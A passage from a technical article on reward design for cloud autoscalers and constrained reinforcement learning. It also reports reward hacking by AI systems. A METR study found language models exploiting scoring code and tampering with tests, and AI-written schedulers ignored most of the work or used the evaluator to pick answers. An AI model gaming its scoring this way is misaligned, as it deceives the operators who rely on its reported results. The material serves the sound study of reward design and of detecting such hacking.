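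Each cycle takes two 15-second steps, so the agent can repeat it 120 times an hour and earn 4.8. In the earlier replica table, a service with four replicas scores about −12 an hour at this weight, so cycling improves its score by 40%. Cycling also adds 120 replica-steps to the usual 960, which raises the bill by 12.5%. If the bonus applies to every replica removed, cycling ten replicas at once earns ten times as much.

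Setting w above 0.05 would stop the cycling because the per-step penalty for a replica would then exceed the bonus. But at that weight, the best policy in the replica table runs three replicas instead of four, so compensating for the badly designed bonus this way would raise violations from 1% to 5% of steps.

The scaling example is hypothetical, but the same mistake has occurred in an experiment. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes how Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent in 1998 to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it moved towards the goal.

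### Bonuses that cancel around a cycle

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to add guidance without creating such a cycle. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to each state s. A state is a complete description of the situation at one step. When the agent moves from s to the next state s′, the added reward is:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

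To encourage scaling down, let Φ be −0.05 times the number of replicas. Ignoring discounting, adding a replica lowers the reward by an extra 0.05, and removing it raises the reward by 0.05. The table compares one cycle of adding and removing a replica with leaving the replica count unchanged.

| Action | Capacity charge | Original bonus | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a replica and run it for one step | −0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |
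| Remove it | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Total including the capacity charge | – | +0.04 | −0.01 |

The shaping terms cancel around the cycle, so only the charge for unnecessary capacity remains. Discounting doesn't make the cycle profitable again. With γ at 0.99, an agent that goes from four replicas to five and back receives −0.0475 and then 0.052, for a discounted total of 0.00398. An agent that stays at four replicas receives 0.002 at each of the two steps, which gives the same discounted total.

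The intermediate terms cancel on every path, as they do with a charge for changes in spending. After T steps, the discounted total is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). As the run gets longer, discounting shrinks the last-state term towards zero and leaves −Φ(first state), which no later action can change.

Klassen explains the proof using the value of an action, which is the discounted return the agent gets if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. Adding F lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the best policy for the new reward is also the best for the old one. The same is true of nearly optimal policies. Ng and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

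The theorem shows that potential-based shaping keeps the best policy for the original reward, so any loophole in that reward remains. If the meter misses half the spending, shaping still leads the agent towards the policy that shifts spending to where the meter doesn't record it.

The end term doesn't vanish in fixed-length training runs. Without discounting, it gives the agent in the example 0.05 more reward for finishing with three replicas instead of four. Removing the fourth replica in the last step also saves the 0.01 capacity charge, and the combined 0.06 exceeds the 0.04 expected violation penalty that the replica prevents. The designer can remove this incentive by setting the potential to zero at the end of the run.

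Clipping the shaping term or switching it off in certain states can also break the cancellation, as in the stream-processing reward described earlier.

The result covers the best policy but not how quickly an agent finds it. Klassen suggests using a potential close to the best achievable future reward from each state, which would make learning easy. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same.

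### Sudden changes in more capable agents

Pan and colleagues tested whether more capable agents exploit faulty rewards more. They built nine faulty rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, an Atari game and insulin treatment for diabetes. They trained agents on the faulty rewards and scored them on the intended goals. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. They also varied the training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

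In five of the nine cases, performance on the intended goal fell as the networks grew. In four of these, the fall was sudden and came with a different kind of behaviour. For example, the larger traffic agents stopped the joining cars. An operator who tested only the smaller agents would have had little warning of these sudden falls.

By the paper's classification, one of the four misweighted rewards led to worse results on the goal, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or only part of the system. A wrong measurement may therefore be more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine hand-built cases are too few to establish this.

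In the diabetes case, the agents minimised a measure of health risk, while the intended goal was to minimise the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall.

In most of the simulations, the faulty reward and the intended goal were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the difference between them. A strong correlation between utilisation and savings in old records therefore doesn't make utilisation a safe proxy for savings. The records cover only earlier policies, and a new agent may find situations where higher utilisation doesn't save money.

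Pan and colleagues also proposed a monitoring test called Polynomaly. A detector receives a trusted agent, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify an unknown agent as acceptable or problematic. Their three simple detectors compared how likely the two agents were to choose each action in the same situation. The score was the probability that a detector would rate a random problematic agent as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. On the COVID-19 task, one detector scored 88.1% and another 45.2%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. In autoscaling, comparing actions could also flag an agent that has found a better way to save money, because its actions will differ from the trusted agent's too.

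### Language models and AI-written schedulers

These experiments used small networks trained for one task each, but recent language models also exploit scoring rules. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores on programming and AI research tasks by exploiting faults in the scoring code or interfering with the test set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and recognised that users didn't want them, so the behaviour was not a simple misunderstanding of the task.

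Asking a model to behave as intended may not be enough. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request didn't prevent the behaviour.

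The closest evidence for resource scaling comes from AI-written programs that schedule or distribute computing work. *AIChilles* (2026) describes the usual process, in which a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them on sample workloads, and the best ones guide the next round. The score works like a reward, although the search changes a program's code instead of training a neural network.

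This process can produce real improvements. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) reports a program that redistributes work among graphics processors 5.0 times as fast as the best known alternative. The work comes from a "mixture-of-experts" model, a language model that contains many specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses only some of them for each input. The program must spread the experts across the processors so that none is overloaded.

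On the same kind of task, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a program that got a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which left out most of the work. The equivalent for an autoscaler is to keep every replica evenly loaded by ignoring most requests. This is a documented case of a program dropping work, but the program was a candidate in an automated search, not a scheduler serving customers.

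Reward hacking was also more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only limited edits. The paper recommends restricting edits so that the model can't alter the parts of the code that guarantee a correct result. An operator can apply the same principle to a scaling agent by letting it change the replica count but not the request filter or the meter.

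*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports another case in a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast. Some programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, used the test's own evaluation to choose among possible answers instead of working out a schedule from the information provided. The best genuine solutions scored about 0.01, while programs that took this shortcut typically scored above 0.015. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the programs, then excluded scores above 0.015. This cutoff removes the most obvious cases, but it would also discard a genuine solution that scored above 0.015 and keep any program that took the shortcut but scored lower.

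## Can a budget limit replace a hand-set penalty?

A designer who has fixed the measurements in a reward still has to choose the penalty weight, w. Few operators can say what a violation is worth, but they usually know how much they can spend or how many violations their SLO allows. In constrained reinforcement learning, the operator sets that number as a limit, and an algorithm looks for the penalty weight that keeps the agent within it.

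### Two ways to set the limit

The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a reinforcement-learning task by its states, its actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward. The constrained version adds one or more constraint costs, each with a limit. Achiam and colleagues write the task as:

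maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total constraint cost, and d is the limit. The totals can be discounted sums or per-step averages.

For an autoscaler, the limit can apply to average spending or to the violation rate, and the agent then minimises the other.

In the earlier seven-replica example, three replicas give violations in 5% of steps and four give them in 1%. With a budget of 3.5 replicas on average, the agent can spend half its time at each count, which gives a violation rate of 3%. An operator who instead fixes the violation rate at 2% needs 3.75 replicas on average.

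The choice matters when traffic grows. Suppose the service needs two more replicas than before to reach the same violation rate. Under the 2% limit, the average rises from 3.75 to 5.75 replicas, which increases the bill by 53%. Under the budget, the bill stays the same, but the violation rate rises from 3% to about 41%, even with the best possible policy.

### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve such a problem is to subtract a penalty for the constraint cost from the reward and adjust its weight, the multiplier, during training. If the limit is on spending and the penalty for a violation is 1, the multiplier is the spending weight w. After each round of training or operation, the algorithm applies this update:

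w ← max(0, w + η × (spending − budget))

The step size η (eta) sets how fast w changes. Spending above the budget raises w and spending below it lowers w. The floor of zero keeps w from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for spending.

The table shows the results of this update on the seven-replica example, with a budget of 3.5 replicas, η = 0.015 and w starting at 0. The calculation assumes the agent always finds the best replica count for the current w.

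| Round | w | Replicas | Change in w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | +0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.0525 | 3 | −0.0075 |
| 3 | 0.0450 | 3 | −0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.0375 | 4 | +0.0075 |
| 5 | 0.0450 | 3 | −0.0075 |
| 6 | 0.0375 | 4 | +0.0075 |

From round 4 onwards, the agent alternates between four replicas and three. No single round uses 3.5 replicas, but the average does.

The first six rounds average 4.0 replicas because the first one was so expensive. The agent never fully makes up for this overspending, but the total doesn't grow. As long as w stays above zero, it equals η times the total overspending so far. After round 3, w never exceeds 0.045, so the total overspending is at most the equivalent of three extra replicas for one round, and the average after 1,000 rounds is about 3.503.

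### Why no fixed weight gives the same result

As with the earlier 2% violation limit, no fixed w reliably produces this mixture. The agent exceeds the budget when w is below 0.04 and leaves part of it unused when w is above 0.04.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) presents a simple task in which no weighted sum of the rewards leads to the desired policy. Fixed penalties therefore can't solve every constrained problem, and neither can standard multiplier methods.

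The second part holds because the multiplier produces the right mixture only across the sequence of rounds, while each round's policy runs a single replica count. An operator who stops training after round 5 and deploys the latest policy gets three replicas all the time, and one who stops after round 6 gets four.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier, w, part of the state the agent observes. During training, the agent learns what to do at each value of w. In operation, w keeps updating and the agent responds to it, so the alternation continues. They prove that the resulting actions are samples from the optimal policy. In a real service, the update could run once an hour so that the agent doesn't start and stop a replica every 15 seconds.

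### Training a neural network under a limit

The replica example assumes that the agent adapts to a new w immediately. A neural network changes gradually, so the policy is still adapting to one weight when w changes again.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) adjusts the penalty weight, λ, slowly enough that the policy trains against a nearly constant penalty. Its algorithm, RCPO, subtracts λ times the constraint cost from the reward at every step. The network that estimates future reward learns fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and λ changes slowest of all. RCPO updates λ from the constraint cost measured over whole runs, so the limit can apply to an average or a probability as well as to a discounted sum.

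*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* tested RCPO on six simulated robots with a 25% limit on average motor torque. Each cell gives average torque followed by reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed weight of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
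| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The same fixed weight left two robots above the limit and stopped HalfCheetah from earning any reward. Without a separate search for each robot, RCPO brought three of the six within the 25% limit and left the other three slightly above it. On Walker2d, the agent without a penalty kept to the limit anyway and scored more than five times as much as RCPO. The ant ended at 15.2%, with almost two fifths of its torque allowance unused. Adjusting the weight automatically therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent uses its budget well.

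Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, CPO, calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of slowly adjusting the old one. It estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and constraint cost, then makes the change that adds the most reward while meeting the limit and staying within a set distance of the current policy. The multiplier comes from this same calculation. If no change within that distance would meet the limit, CPO takes a step to reduce the constraint cost, regardless of reward.

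CPO comes with a worst-case guarantee. After an update from a policy that meets the limit, the discounted constraint cost exceeds the limit by at most:

√(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here δ is the permitted size of the update, and ε is the largest expected change in constraint cost, in any state, from taking one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ at 0.99, δ at 0.01 and ε at 0.1, the bound is 140. An agent that incurred a constraint cost of 1 at every step forever would reach a discounted total of only 100, so the guarantee rules out nothing here. The experiments are better evidence for CPO, which kept the constraint cost almost exactly at the limit in two simple tasks with a point-like robot.

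*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) cites a comparison in which simpler multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better. CPO's updates also take more computation, so much of the later work has tried to improve the multiplier.

### Multipliers that overshoot

With a poorly chosen step size η, the multiplier update can keep average use within the budget while the service often misses its SLO. Suppose η is 0.3 instead of 0.015 in the replica example. Running seven replicas in the first round pushes w up to 1.05, at which the best choice is a single replica. Then w falls to 0.30 and the agent runs two. Then w reaches zero and the agent returns to seven. This cycle averages 3.33 replicas, which is within the budget, but the service misses its SLO in 43% of steps, compared with 3% at the smaller step size.

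With a very small η of 0.001, the agent stays above the budget for more than 60 rounds before it first tries three replicas.

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation using control theory, the engineering of devices such as thermostats. The multiplier adds up past overspending, so it keeps rising until spending has come back down to the limit. At that point it is at its highest and pushes spending further down. Their alternative uses three terms:

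λ = max(0, K_P × Δ + K_I × I + K_D × D)

- Δ is the current excess over the limit, which makes the penalty react at once and also ease off at once.
- I is the accumulated excess, as in the ordinary update.
- D is the latest increase in constraint cost, or zero if it fell, which lets the penalty rise before the agent reaches the limit.

This is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and the three K values, called gains, set the strength of each term. Stooke and colleagues tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and avoid hazards. The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most tasks. Adding the proportional term damped both for a wide range of K_I. A large K_I on its own also removed the oscillation, but it made λ jump between extremes, and the agents earned less reward.

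The gains depend on the units. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but every gain then has to be ten times as large for training to proceed the same way. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the two parts of each update to equal size. With this change, training went almost identically when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

The original PID results used hand-tuned gains, and *CSPO* later suggests that good settings don't transfer reliably. In its comparison, the PID method scored 6.4 and an ordinary multiplier scored 21.8 on a task where a point-like robot moves to a series of goals. On HalfCheetah, the PID method did better, scoring 2,798 to the multiplier's 1,841. The comparison doesn't overturn the earlier results, because its implementations and settings differ from the original ones.

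The method in *CSPO* keeps the multiplier but adds a temporary correction while the agent is over the limit. The correction grows with the excess and shrinks with the steepness of the constraint, which is how much a small change in the policy affects the constrained quantity. Steepness matters in the replica example when the limit is on violations. Going from one replica to two removes 0.70 violations per step, while going from six to seven removes 0.0004, so a correction that is right for the second case would be far too strong for the first.

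The researchers compared their method with 11 others on nine simulated tasks, with a limit of 25 on the constraint cost. On average, it stayed within the limit on all nine. On the four navigation tasks, it earned the highest reward of the methods that kept to the limit. On HalfCheetah, several methods earned higher rewards, including FOCOPS, which scored 2,871 to the method's 2,008 and also met the limit. The correction relies on good estimates of steepness, which the researchers expect to be noisy when constraint costs are rare or change abruptly. SLO violations are often both, so the method may work less well for autoscalers than for robots.

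Overshooting is especially slow to correct when the limit allows almost no violations. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) considers a required safety probability of 99.9%. Even a policy that is always safe beats this by only 0.1 percentage points, so the accumulated excess falls by only 0.001 per round. If an untrained autoscaler with a 0.1% violation limit misses its SLO in half of all steps for ten rounds, the accumulated excess reaches 4.99 and takes 4,990 rounds without violations to clear. Until then, the agent pays for more capacity than it needs. Peng and colleagues stop adding to the accumulated excess while the current violation rate is far above the limit, which improved results in a simulated car-following task.

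### Limits in real autoscalers

Sachidananda and Sivaraman (2021) present COLA in *Collective Autoscaling for Cloud Microservices*. It minimises an application's bill while keeping its response time below a target. They argue that operators can't easily translate such a target into a CPU threshold. On one demonstration online shop, a 50% threshold met a 50-millisecond target at 400 requests a second, but the threshold had to drop to 30% at 600 requests a second.

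COLA searches for good allocations before deployment. For each traffic level, it finds the microservice whose CPU utilisation rises most under load, tries different numbers of machines for it, then moves on to the next one until the application meets the target. Testing every combination would be impractical, because ten microservices with one to five machines each have almost ten million combinations, which would take more than nine years at 30 seconds per measurement.

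Within the search, COLA scores each allocation with this reward:

r = −λ × max(0, latency − target) − number of machines

While latency is above the target, another machine is worth adding if it removes more than 1 ÷ λ milliseconds of the excess. Suppose one more machine would cut latency from 58 milliseconds to the target of 50. COLA leaves the machine out if λ is 0.1, because the reduction of 8 milliseconds is below the threshold of 10, but adds it if λ is 0.2, because the threshold drops to 5. The search starts with a small λ and tries again with a larger one if it fails to meet the target. A λ that is somewhat too large does little harm because the latency penalty disappears once the service meets its target.

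Sachidananda and Sivaraman tested COLA on five applications with between one and 64 microservices. COLA met the latency target on 53 of 63 workloads, where it cost an average of 19.3% less than the next cheapest autoscaler and was cheapest on 48. On the ten workloads where COLA missed the target, the cheapest autoscaler that met it cost 69.9% more. In most cases, the savings paid for the training within a week. The workloads were artificial, with traffic held constant for 10 to 15 minutes at a time.

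These results support searching for an allocation that meets a limit, but they don't measure how much the adjustable weight contributes. Three of the five competing autoscalers were machine-learning systems that used the same reward formula as COLA, so COLA's advantage over them must come largely from its search method. COLA also has no learned policy for traffic above its training range, where it hands control back to the Kubernetes autoscaler.

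*SLA-MORL* (Mostafa, Mohan and Wang) changes the weights while the agent is working. The agent adds or removes processors while machine-learning models train, and the user chooses whether time or cost has priority. With cost priority, the weights are 0.1 for time, 0.6 for cost and 0.3 for utilisation. When a job misses one of its targets, the system rates the severity of the violation from 0 to 1, adds half that value to the corresponding weight, and rescales all three weights to add up to 1.

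If a job with cost priority misses its time target with a severity of 0.8, the time weight rises from 0.1 to 0.5 before rescaling. The final weights are 0.36 for time, 0.43 for cost and 0.21 for utilisation. Even at the highest severity, the time weight only equals the cost weight, at 0.4 each. The adjustment also depends only on the current miss, so a target missed a hundred times gets no more weight than one missed for the first time by the same amount. A multiplier would keep rising until the job met the target.

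This may partly explain why compliance remained limited. Across 13 training jobs, the agent met its targets 62% of the time with time priority and 82% with balanced priorities, compared with 17% and 39% for a fixed allocation. Mostafa and colleagues report that fixed weights lowered compliance by 31% on average. Their figures warrant some caution because the paper gives the average time saving as 63.7% in one table and 67.2% in another, and its text contains a stray line from a chatbot's interface.

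### Budgets that no policy can meet

A multiplier settles only if some policy can meet the limit. Suppose the operator requires at least two replicas and then cuts the budget to an average of 1.5. The agent soon runs two replicas all the time, which is still half a replica over budget, so w rises by 0.0075 every round indefinitely.

The damage continues after the operator corrects the mistake. After 1,000 hourly rounds, w is above 7. If the operator restores the budget to 3.5, w falls by 0.0225 per round, and the agent keeps running two replicas until w drops below 0.25. That takes about two weeks. During that time, the service misses its SLO in 30% of steps, even though the budget would allow a third replica and often a fourth.

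The theory behind these methods excludes such cases. Tessler and colleagues assume that reducing the constraint cost step by step always leads to a policy that meets the limit. *CSPO* assumes that some policy meets it with room to spare. Both let the designer cap the multiplier w so that it can't grow endlessly. But if no policy can meet the limit, w rises to its cap and stays there. Tessler and colleagues point out that the constraint then acts only as a penalty, with the cap as its maximum strength. The cap is then a fixed weight set by the designer, so an autoscaler should alert a person when w stays at its cap.

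### Averages that hide a bad hour

A limit on an average only loosely constrains individual hours. An average of 3.5 replicas over a 30-day month allows an agent to run three replicas in every hour except one, and 363 in that hour. Similarly, a limit that allows violations for 1% of the month permits an outage of more than seven hours.

The best policy under an average limit may even include such outages. In the earlier example of growing traffic, the service needs two more replicas but its budget stays at 3.5. It then fails in every step with three or fewer replicas and in 30% of steps with four. The policy with the fewest violations runs five replicas for five eighths of the time and one for the rest, which meets the budget exactly but leaves the service down for nine hours a day.

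Many constrained algorithms also limit only the expected total, averaged over possible runs. Peng and colleagues estimate that any particular run then has a roughly 50% chance of breaking the limit. If monthly bills are spread evenly around the budget, about half of them will exceed it. Discounting makes later spending count less towards the limit. With γ at 0.99, spending 1,000 steps (about four hours) into a run counts for less than 0.01% of its value.

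Jiang and colleagues address the difference between runs by adding the constraint cost accumulated so far to the state. An autoscaler that has used 90% of its monthly budget with ten days left can then act differently from one that has used 50%. Tracking the total also lets the operator require that the bill exceed 2,520 replica-hours in at most 5% of months, or limit the average bill in the worst 5% of months.

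Designers also have to choose how severely to penalize an agent for exceeding its limit. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) discusses an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that gives a reward of minus infinity once the agent has exceeded its limit, so that it should almost never do so. The paper's own method instead subtracts a bounded amount from the reward as the running total moves further past the limit. This suits services that run indefinitely and can make up for an expensive hour later, but it doesn't prevent that hour. An operator who can't afford even one such hour needs a hard spending cap outside the agent.

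### What the operator still has to choose

A budget is easier to state than a value for w, but it still implies a price for violations. In the replica example, w stays close to 0.04, which means that one more replica would prevent about 0.04 violations per step. At $0.0005 per replica-step, preventing a violation would cost 1.25 cents, which the operator is declining to spend. If a violation costs the shop five cents, the budget is too small and should allow four replicas. The multiplier is worth monitoring because it lets the operator check a budget against a rough idea of what violations cost.

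The algorithms also have their own settings. Tessler and colleagues started λ at 0 for the robots and at 0.6 for a rover crossing a field of rocks, with step sizes that differed by a factor of 50. *CSPO* fixes the strength of its correction at 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation, and also proposes a rule that sets it from the size of the violation. These choices affect how quickly and smoothly an agent reaches the limit, and a bad one can cause great harm while average spending stays within the budget, as the example with an η of 0.3 shows.

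The operator must also decide what counts towards the limit. A limit on the number of replicas has the same loophole as a charge per replica, because the agent can meet it by switching to fewer but larger replicas that cost more in total.

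## Do language-model agents learn to spend sensibly from cost penalties?

Like any autoscaler, a language-model agent spends the operator's money when it rents machines. The agent itself also costs money to run, because model providers charge for each token (a piece of text, usually shorter than a word) and many tools charge for each call.

Designers can make the agent take account of these costs in three ways. They can penalize the costs during training, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can also put scores for past decisions in the prompt, or state a budget there. Scores and budgets don't change the parameters, so they affect the agent only while they are in the prompt.

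### Penalties on long reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes thousands of tokens of them. The simplest training penalty charges for each token:

r = correct − β × tokens

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β (beta) is the penalty per token. Suppose a model gets a hard question right 60% of the time with 500 tokens and 90% of the time with 5,000. The extra 4,500 tokens add 0.3 to the expected reward before the penalty, so they are worthwhile if β is below about 0.00007. On an easy question, where they raise accuracy only from 97% to 98%, they are worthwhile only if β is below about 0.000002. If β is between these two values, the best policy reasons at length on the hard question and answers the easy one briefly. If β is above the higher value, the best policy answers both briefly, despite the lower accuracy.

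Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each answer with other correct answers to the same question:

r = correct × (1 − α × f)

The factor f rises from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones, and is 0.5 at the average length. The strength α is below 1, so a correct answer always scores more than a wrong one, but the model can still raise its average reward by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers. With α at 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, and a correct answer one standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95. Shortening answers by that much raises the average reward even if accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. With α at 0.4, it does so even if accuracy falls to about 81%. As answers get shorter, the average they are compared with also falls, so the model still has an incentive to shorten them until further cuts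 would reduce accuracy too much.

A wrong answer scores zero under this formula whether it takes 100 tokens or 100,000, so the formula doesn't reward a model for giving up early on a problem it can't solve.

The technical report on Kimi k1.5 (2025), a model from the company Moonshot AI, describes a length score that does penalise long failures. It compares several answers to the same question and gives each one:

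λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) ÷ (longest − shortest)

A correct answer receives λ, while a wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and zero otherwise. Training then multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness.

| Answer | λ | Length score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 tokens, right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 tokens, wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 |
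| 5,000 tokens, right | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The Kimi developers found that the length penalty could slow early training, so they first trained without it and added it later. This resembles the earlier advice to let an autoscaling agent learn the task before the cost penalty becomes strong.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trains a model to match the number of tokens requested in the prompt. Training subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for every token by which the answer misses that target, in either direction, so a correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short scores 0.7 instead of 1. The user, not the model, decides how many tokens an answer should take. The model learns to comply even when the target is far too low, because a correct answer more than 3,333 tokens over the target scores less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

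### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

The training algorithm can change how strongly a penalty acts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three answers of 400, 500 and 600 tokens are all correct:

| β | Rewards | After normalisation |
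|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.996, 0.995, 0.994 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| 0.001 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

When every answer is right, the answers differ only in length, and the division removes the scale of that difference, so a hundredfold increase in the penalty has no effect. If one answer is wrong, the gap of 1 between right and wrong again far outweighs the smaller penalty. On questions the model always gets right, even a tiny β pushes it towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one would, until some of them start to fail. Lowering β to protect accuracy may therefore change little on easy questions.

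### Charging for tool calls

A model that can search the web or run code has to decide when a call is worth making. *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025) trains models to make fewer calls by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by:

cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c))

Here m is the number of calls and c is a constant that sets how fast the reward falls as calls increase. With c at 10, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 with no calls, 0.97 with one, 0.71 with five and 0.5 with ten.

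Suppose the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time with tools. Answering from memory earns an average reward of 0.6. Using tools earns 0.87 if the question needs one call, 0.64 if it needs five and 0.45 if it needs ten. At ten calls, the best policy is therefore to answer from memory, even though 40% of those answers will be wrong.

In the paper's tests on question-answering benchmarks, the method cut tool calls by up to about 70% with comparable accuracy. Those savings may not carry over to an agent that manages cloud resources. A model can memorise the answers to many general-knowledge questions, but it has to check how many machines are running. The formula also penalises every call equally, so it has the same flaw as a charge per replica that ignores replica size. A model could replace ten cheap lookups with one expensive call and score higher.

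Pricing calls in money avoids this. For example, a program called a router can choose between a small model that costs $0.001 per question and is right 80% of the time, and a large one that costs $0.02 and is right 90% of the time. The large model is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than $0.19, which is the extra cost of $0.019 divided by the 0.1 gain in accuracy.

### Learning from scores in the prompt

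Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIR*, use a language model as an autoscaler without training it. Their system manages pipelines that prepare data on ordinary processors, run a neural network on a graphics processor (GPU) and then process the output. Every 30 seconds it goes through the same steps:

1. It collects response times, queue lengths, utilisation and the current allocation.
2. It picks 15 past decisions to show the model, favouring those made in similar situations and those with surprising rewards.
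3. The model proposes new settings. In a small share of rounds, 15% at first and later 5%, the system makes a random change instead, because language models often explore too little on their own.
4. A separate program cuts back any proposal that exceeds fixed limits, such as two replicas per stage at a time.
5. After the pipeline settles, the system calculates a reward and stores the decision if the reward is positive.

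The reward has five parts. Latency here is P99 latency, the response time that 99% of requests stay under.

| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Latency | 0.7 × (latency before − latency after) ÷ baseline latency |
| Cost | −0.3 × (cost after − cost before) ÷ cost budget |
| SLO penalty | 1 − (latency after ÷ target)², only during a violation |
| Bonus for acting | 0.3 × severity of the violation × size of the change |
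| Trade-off score | 1 to 2 if no recorded result is better on both latency and cost, otherwise below 0.8 |

The quadratic SLO penalty is 0.21 when latency is 10% over the target and 3 when it is twice the target. The cost term penalizes only changes in spending, so ongoing spending affects the reward only through the trade-off score. That score is still at least 1 for a very expensive allocation if it is the fastest on record.

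The model's memory can also store a wasteful decision as a success. The trade-off score is at least 0.33, while an increase in spending within the budget lowers the reward by at most 0.3. If the SLO is met and latency doesn't rise, the total is therefore positive however much of the budget the decision wastes. Su and colleagues discard about 30% of decisions for having negative rewards, but by this formula higher spending alone can't be the reason. The model can still learn to spend less by comparing high rewards with low ones, but none of its examples is marked as a failure for costing too much.

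### What the bonus for acting could encourage

The bonus is meant to make the model respond to a violation at several stages at once. Its severity factor is the fraction by which latency exceeds the target. The size of the change is the number of replicas added or removed, plus half a point for each stage changed and smaller amounts for changes to processors and memory. The formula uses absolute values, so removing a replica during a violation earns the same bonus as adding one.

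Suppose latency is 20% over the target, and two more replicas at one overloaded stage would fix it. That change has a size of 2.5 and earns a bonus of 0.15. Adding two replicas at all three stages has a size of 7.5 and earns 0.45. The extra 0.3 equals the penalty for raising spending by $100 an hour, the entire cost budget set in the system's prompt. The trade-off score discourages the larger change by subtracting at least 0.2 once a cheaper result with the same latency is on record. But the bonus grows with the severity of the violation, so at twice the target latency, the unnecessary replicas earn an extra 1.5.

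A change can earn reward even if it doesn't help. If latency stays 20% over the target after all six replicas are added, the SLO penalty is 0.44 and the bonus of 0.45 cancels it. The total, including the trade-off score, is positive, so the system stores the failed attempt as an example to learn from.

Su and colleagues report no such behaviour, and several parts of their design make it less likely. The model receives rewards but not the formula used to calculate them, and its instructions put low latency first and low cost second. The system also waits 60 seconds between increases and 120 seconds between reductions, which slows any cycle of adding and removing replicas. Limiting the bonus to capacity added at the overloaded stage would remove most of the incentive to make large, unhelpful changes.

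### Did the scores help?

Su and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time on an image-classification pipeline, with three runs per version. These are the versions that bear on the reward:

| Version | P99 latency | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 902 ms | – |
| No past decisions in the prompt | 1,054 ms | −1.7% |
| Equal weights for latency and cost | 936 ms | −3.9% |
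| Cost-focused weights | 1,149 ms | −3.1% |
| Linear SLO penalty | 962 ms | −4.1% |
| No bonus for acting | 1,006 ms | −2.7% |

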